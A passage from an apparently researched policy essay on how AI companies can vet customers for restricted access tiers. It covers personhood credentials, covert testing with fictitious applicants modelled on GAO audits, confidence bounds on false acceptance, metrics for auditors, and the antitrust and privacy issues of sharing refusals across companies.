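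A company could use this to limit each person to one application without learning who they are. If each application has a 5% chance of approval, a group of five people would have a 23% chance of getting at least one approved, compared with 64% if the group could send 20. The company would still have to let honest people correct mistakes, perhaps by adding documents to their original application.

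Neither the issuer of a personhood credential nor other services could trace what its holder did, even if they worked together. This privacy matters to some applicants. One expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. But a company cannot check a professional accreditation without knowing whose it is, so these credentials would suit only the first stage of vetting or a low tier.

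These credentials also limit applications imperfectly. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if a company accepted credentials from three issuers, five people could have up to 15 credentials. People can lend or sell their credentials, as some Americans lent their identities to North Korean IT workers. Proving that someone is a real person also doesn't show that they have good intentions. Adler and colleagues warn that designers must also consider equal access, free expression, the power of issuers, and attacks and errors. If an issuer wrongly rejected someone, that person could lose access to every service that required its credential.

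### Testing with fictitious applicants

A company can test its vetting by submitting its own test applicants and counting how many are approved, even though it can't count the adversaries among its customers. GAO has tested government programmes this way for years.

In October 2024, GAO applied for subsidised health insurance on behalf of four invented people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved all four. It asked the two online applicants for proof of identity and accepted invented documents, but it never asked the two who applied through brokers. It confirmed one applicant's income based on documents that GAO had not sent. For 2025, GAO applied on behalf of 20 invented people. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application when a broker stopped replying. Bagdoyan reported that 18 still had cover in September.

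An AI company may have several routes into an access tier, such as a web form, a sales team and a cloud provider. It should test each of them, because an adversary will look for the weakest.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test that is closer to AI vetting, because the applicants were organisations seeking something dangerous. GAO set up three companies, rented empty premises for them and applied to three regulators for licences to hold radioactive material. Officials from all three regulators visited the premises, but only one regulator granted a licence. The three used essentially the same guidance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The official who approved the licence handed it over at the end of the visit, without having followed all the procedures.

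A private company has less freedom than GAO to invent documents. It could instead recruit people to apply under their real names with an invented project, and get permission from any outside firm that checks their identities. The reviewers should not know which applications are tests, but a small separate team should, so that it can close any account a tester obtains.

The test should continue after approval. Testers can send harmless, pre-agreed requests that the company's monitoring should flag, and record how long the company takes to close the account.

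### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company refuses all 60 of its test applicants. If its true false acceptance rate is *a*, and the decisions are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *a*)⁶⁰. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*a* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If every test is refused, the upper limit on the false acceptance rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. After 60 refusals in a row, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. A single approval among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%.

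A rate per application also says little about a determined group. The last column restates each limit for a group that makes 20 attempts, using the formula for the chance that at least one applicant passes:

| Tests, all refused | Highest plausible rate per application | Same limit for a group making 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 569 | 0.5% | 10% |

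A company that reported "no approvals in 60 tests" could therefore have a tier that most persistent groups would get into.

These figures assume that a group learns nothing from its refusals. To test without that assumption, the company could run whole campaigns, in which a team makes up to 20 attempts and adapts after each one. If 29 such campaigns all failed, the company could be 95% confident that a similar team would have at most a 10% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. That would take 580 applications, only 11 more than the 569 separate tests in the table.

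Few companies will run hundreds of tests, but a handful can still reveal faults. Regulators licensed one of GAO's three companies, which is too small a sample to show how often they license impostors, since the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. But that one approval led regulators to retrain staff and re-examine how they checked applicants. A company should also change its testers' profiles periodically, because the results apply only to adversaries who resemble those testers.

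### Figures for an auditor

An operator could report four figures to an auditor:

| Figure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance after *k* linked attempts, for example 1, 5 and 20 | Covert test campaigns | The testers may be less skilled than real adversaries |
| Time from first misuse to revocation | Approved test accounts and confirmed cases | Leaving out accounts that nobody caught makes it look short |
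| Share of removals overturned | Appeals, plus a second review of a random sample | It looks low if customers cannot appeal |
| Honest rejection rate | A second review of a random sample of refusals | An average can hide one group that does badly |

The auditor should see all four together, because a company can easily improve one while making another worse. Refusing everybody would reduce acceptance to zero. Closing every suspicious account within an hour would shorten the time to revocation but cause more mistaken removals.

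The average time to revocation is misleadingly short if it leaves out misused accounts that are still open. Suppose the company closes six of ten misused test accounts after ten days each and has not noticed the other four after 180 days. The average for the closed accounts is ten days, but the average for all ten is at least 78. The ten-day figure would also badly understate the share of time a group has access if it replaces accounts as they are closed.

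To estimate the honest rejection rate, the company could give an independent reviewer a random 27 of the 108 refusals in the earlier example. If the reviewer judges that 25 of the 27 applicants were honest, the company has probably refused about 100 honest people, or 10% of all honest applicants. The reviewer will also make mistakes, but at least shouldn't be told why the company refused each person.

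That 10% could be the average of a 5% rate among 900 applicants from established institutions and a 55% rate among 100 from newer ones. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy are often biased against new and poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. The auditor should therefore see the rate for each type of applicant.

### Sharing refusals between companies

A group that one company refuses can improve its application and try another. Suppose it makes four attempts at each of three companies, with a 5% chance of approval each time. Its chance of at least one approval is 46%. If each company recognised the group after refusing it once, and cut its chance on each later attempt to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 22%. If the companies also warned one another after the first refusal, it would fall to 15%.

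Most of that improvement comes from each company keeping its own records, which needs no agreement with anyone. Sharing matters more as the number of companies grows. With ten companies, sharing would reduce the group's chance from 56% to 36%.

Sales of radioactive material show what can happen when sellers have no shared check. In one test, GAO obtained a single licence, altered a copy, and used both versions to arrange purchases from two suppliers. The combined orders came to a more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a later test in which two suppliers accepted forged licences. A third order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO recommended requiring suppliers to confirm each licence with the regulator, but by March 2026 the NRC had not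 required this for that category of material.

AI companies already share some warnings. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the exchange covers threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and can include details of potential attackers. Members might therefore share a forged application, but probably not an ordinary refusal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation that broke their terms.

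The main privacy objection is that sharing refusals spreads mistakes. If three companies each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent, only one honest applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If two of the companies copied the third's refusals, one in ten would be. The researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI turned down might then have had access to neither.

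Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to turn away the same customer could be accused of a boycott, and a list of applicants reveals who wants to buy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 US policy statement supported sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, as distinct from sensitive business information such as prices and customers. The fingerprint of a device used for a forged application resembles a sign of attack, while a list of every firm a company has refused looks more like customer information.

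People disagree about how serious this obstacle is. The forum's director testified that competition law had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI says it needs no waiver to work with rivals on safety. Mondaq reports that current and former federal antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption, and that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any company with a concern.

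A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, including help with biological and cyber weapons. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. Warning a rival about a forged identity would probably meet that test, but passing on every refusal, including those for missing paperwork, probably would not.

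A narrower arrangement would address many of the objections. Companies could share only records of confirmed fraud, delete each entry after a fixed period and treat a match as a reason to look more closely. Each company would still make its own decision, and would tell applicants about any match so they could contest it.

They would also need to protect the identifiers they exchange. Hashing a passport number, which always turns the same number into the same code, would give little protection on its own. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so anyone with the list could hash them all and work out whose passports were on it. Hashing with a secret key held by an outside body would make this much harder.

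Personhood credentials would not help companies warn one another about a fraudster, because they are designed to give each company a different pseudonym for the same person. The companies would have to collect other identifying information, which would remove much of the privacy that the credentials offer.
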